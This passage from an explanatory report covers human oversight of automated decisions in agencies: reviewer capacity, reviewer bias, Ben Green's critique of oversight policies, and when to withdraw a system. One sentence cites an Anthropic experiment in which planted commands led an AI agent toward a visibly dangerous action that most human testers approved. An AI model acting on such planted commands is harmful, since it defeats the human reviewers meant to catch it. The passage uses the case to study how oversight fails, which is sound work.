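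Some of the budget should still go to cases that the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. If the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25. If it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. In the simulation, ordinary review therefore made the result depend less on how well the AI worked.

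But more review is not always safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that once reviewers reach their limit, every additional case takes attention that a dangerous one will need. An agency that adds a check should therefore consider which existing one it can drop.

### Reviewers' own bias

A person who can correct a biased result can also introduce their own bias. EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Those who saw recommendations from a system designed to be fair were no more inclined to follow them than those who saw recommendations from a system that was not. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing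 advice, and that some judges outperformed the algorithm.

Human review can reduce bias too. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in American child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. When staff worked without an algorithm, the share of cases they selected was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. Staff who saw the algorithm's score produced smaller disparities than staff who worked without it, and smaller disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone.

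Since the effect differs between settings, an organisation has to measure it, for example by comparing how often reviewers help applicants from different groups. It can also ask reviewers a narrower question. Asking whether an eviction record belongs to the applicant leaves far less room for prejudice than asking whether she would be a good tenant, because it has a factual answer that a colleague can check.

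### Ben Green's objection

A more fundamental criticism is that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a bad system acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion and seven demanded "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research contradicts this. People often follow wrong advice and override good advice. A right to ask for review afterwards also depends on the person harmed knowing about it and using it.

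Green thinks the policies then give false reassurance. He cites a Wisconsin case in which the state's highest court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score never changes a sentence, it is useless, and if it sometimes does, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

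Oversight can also shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

Much of Green's evidence concerns people who check a prediction, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They rarely have a better source than the algorithm, and they may never find out whether they were right. A clerk who compares two dates of birth, or looks up whether someone still has a British employer, has an easier task and independent evidence. Green's argument is therefore strongest against relying on reviewers who see little more than a score. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers approved a visibly dangerous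 action, which suggests that the argument also has some force when reviewers can see more than that.

He proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and use it only after public review and approval. He isn't arguing for leaving decisions to software. Such a review would need evidence like a timetable and the results of planted-error tests. This evidence also makes it harder to blame the reviewer. If the agency's own timetable shows that the agent had to start by 8 am and the office opened at 9 am, the fault lies with whoever set the schedule. EDPS likewise recommends that after a failure, organisations ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, rather than why the operator missed one.

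### When to fix or withdraw the system

The EDPS checklist says that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, but it does not define "frequent". The rule fits systems that act on their results unless somebody stops them. It should not count against software meant to pick out cases for a person to examine, such as a bank's fraud alerts.

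A tested checkpoint can show when a system has reached that stage. Suppose that over ten lettings the software removes 120 applicants for eviction records, and the agent correctly reinstates 42 of them. If planted errors suggest that she catches 70% of wrong removals, the total is about

*42 ÷ 0.7 = 60 wrong removals*

Half of the removals were wrong, and 18 people lost their chance despite her work. The agency should stop the automatic removals until it has fixed the matching, even though the 42 reinstatements might look like proof that oversight works. Adding a second reviewer would cost more and still miss some people. Green draws the same conclusion about any algorithm that officials trust only if people override it often, and about any that ignores something the decision must consider. The agency should improve such an algorithm, or stop using it if that fails.

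Withdrawing the system is also better if the timetable has no useful checkpoint and none of the four changes can create one. EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for the police to arrest and search. An officer who later finds the match was wrong can release the suspect but cannot undo the arrest. The police should not use such a system for arrests unless someone can verify each match before they act on it.

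Some systems have flaws that no reviewer could correct at any step. EDPS gives the example of emotion recognition in recruitment, which it says organisations should reject outright. If a score for enthusiasm does not measure enthusiasm, a recruiter cannot tell which candidates' scores are wrong, however early she sees them.
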